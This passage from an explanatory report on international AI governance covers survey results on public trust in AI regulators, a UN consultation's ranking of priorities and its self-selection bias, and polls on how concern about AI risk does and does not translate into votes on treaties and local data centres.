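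An international body could face distrust if the United States or China ran it. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey from spring 2025, more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This is a problem for Altman's American-led forum and the organisation that China hosts in Shanghai. The result doesn't show that people would trust a body in which all these governments had a vote, and many may prefer national rules.

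### The UN consultation

The United Nations spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups before the Geneva dialogue, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing power) first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

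Governments decide whether their countries join a global body, so their ranking matters more than their share of the submissions. A body that offered only safety rules would give a country without frontier developers little of what it asked for, yet still expect it to pay for trained officials and audits. Offering only training and computing power would not restrain the developers. The IAEA and the Montreal Protocol's fund dealt with a similar problem by combining rules with technology or money.

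The ranking doesn't measure how far apart the priorities are. If governments had divided 100 points among their goals, they might have given capacity-building 40 and safety 38, or capacity-building 70 and safety 10. In the first case, a modest fund might win poorer countries' support for inspections, but in the second, they might resist spending any of a small budget on inspectors. Governments also disagreed with each other. At Geneva, the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom, while the American representative emphasised adoption and growth.

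Ministries within a government may differ too. If digital ministries wrote most of the submissions, the ranking may understate concern about jobs.

People and organisations chose whether to write, so the submissions don't measure how common each view is. Suppose 100,000 organisations take an interest in AI, and 20,000 put safety first while 80,000 put capacity-building first. If 1 in 20 of the safety group writes to the UN and 1 in 160 of the others does, the UN receives 1,000 letters in favour of safety and 500 in favour of capacity-building. Two-thirds of the letters would favour safety, although only a fifth of the organisations put it first. More letters wouldn't correct this bias, whereas a larger random sample makes a poll more precise.

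Self-selection is a smaller problem for the governments' ranking, because its purpose is to learn what the negotiating governments want, and there are at most 193 of them. But a government that made no submission can still vote against a proposal or refuse to join, and one that did may have asked for more than it expects to get.

### From opinion to votes

People can hold strong opinions about AI and still vote on other issues. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named it as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all respondents, left AI off their list.

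Some may not have thought much about the question before a pollster asked it. Others may doubt that voting would help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. The 6 percent may also be out of date, since Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major political races by October.

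In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, so supporters would need votes from both parties. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Republican senator could agree with most constituents that AI is moving too fast and still lose few votes by opposing a treaty.

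Voters can act more directly on local disputes. In Annenberg's survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported it. A resident who objects to a data centre can vote against the councillor who approved it. A treaty on frontier AI would have no single site to object to, and senators might not vote on it until years after a candidate campaigned on supporting it.
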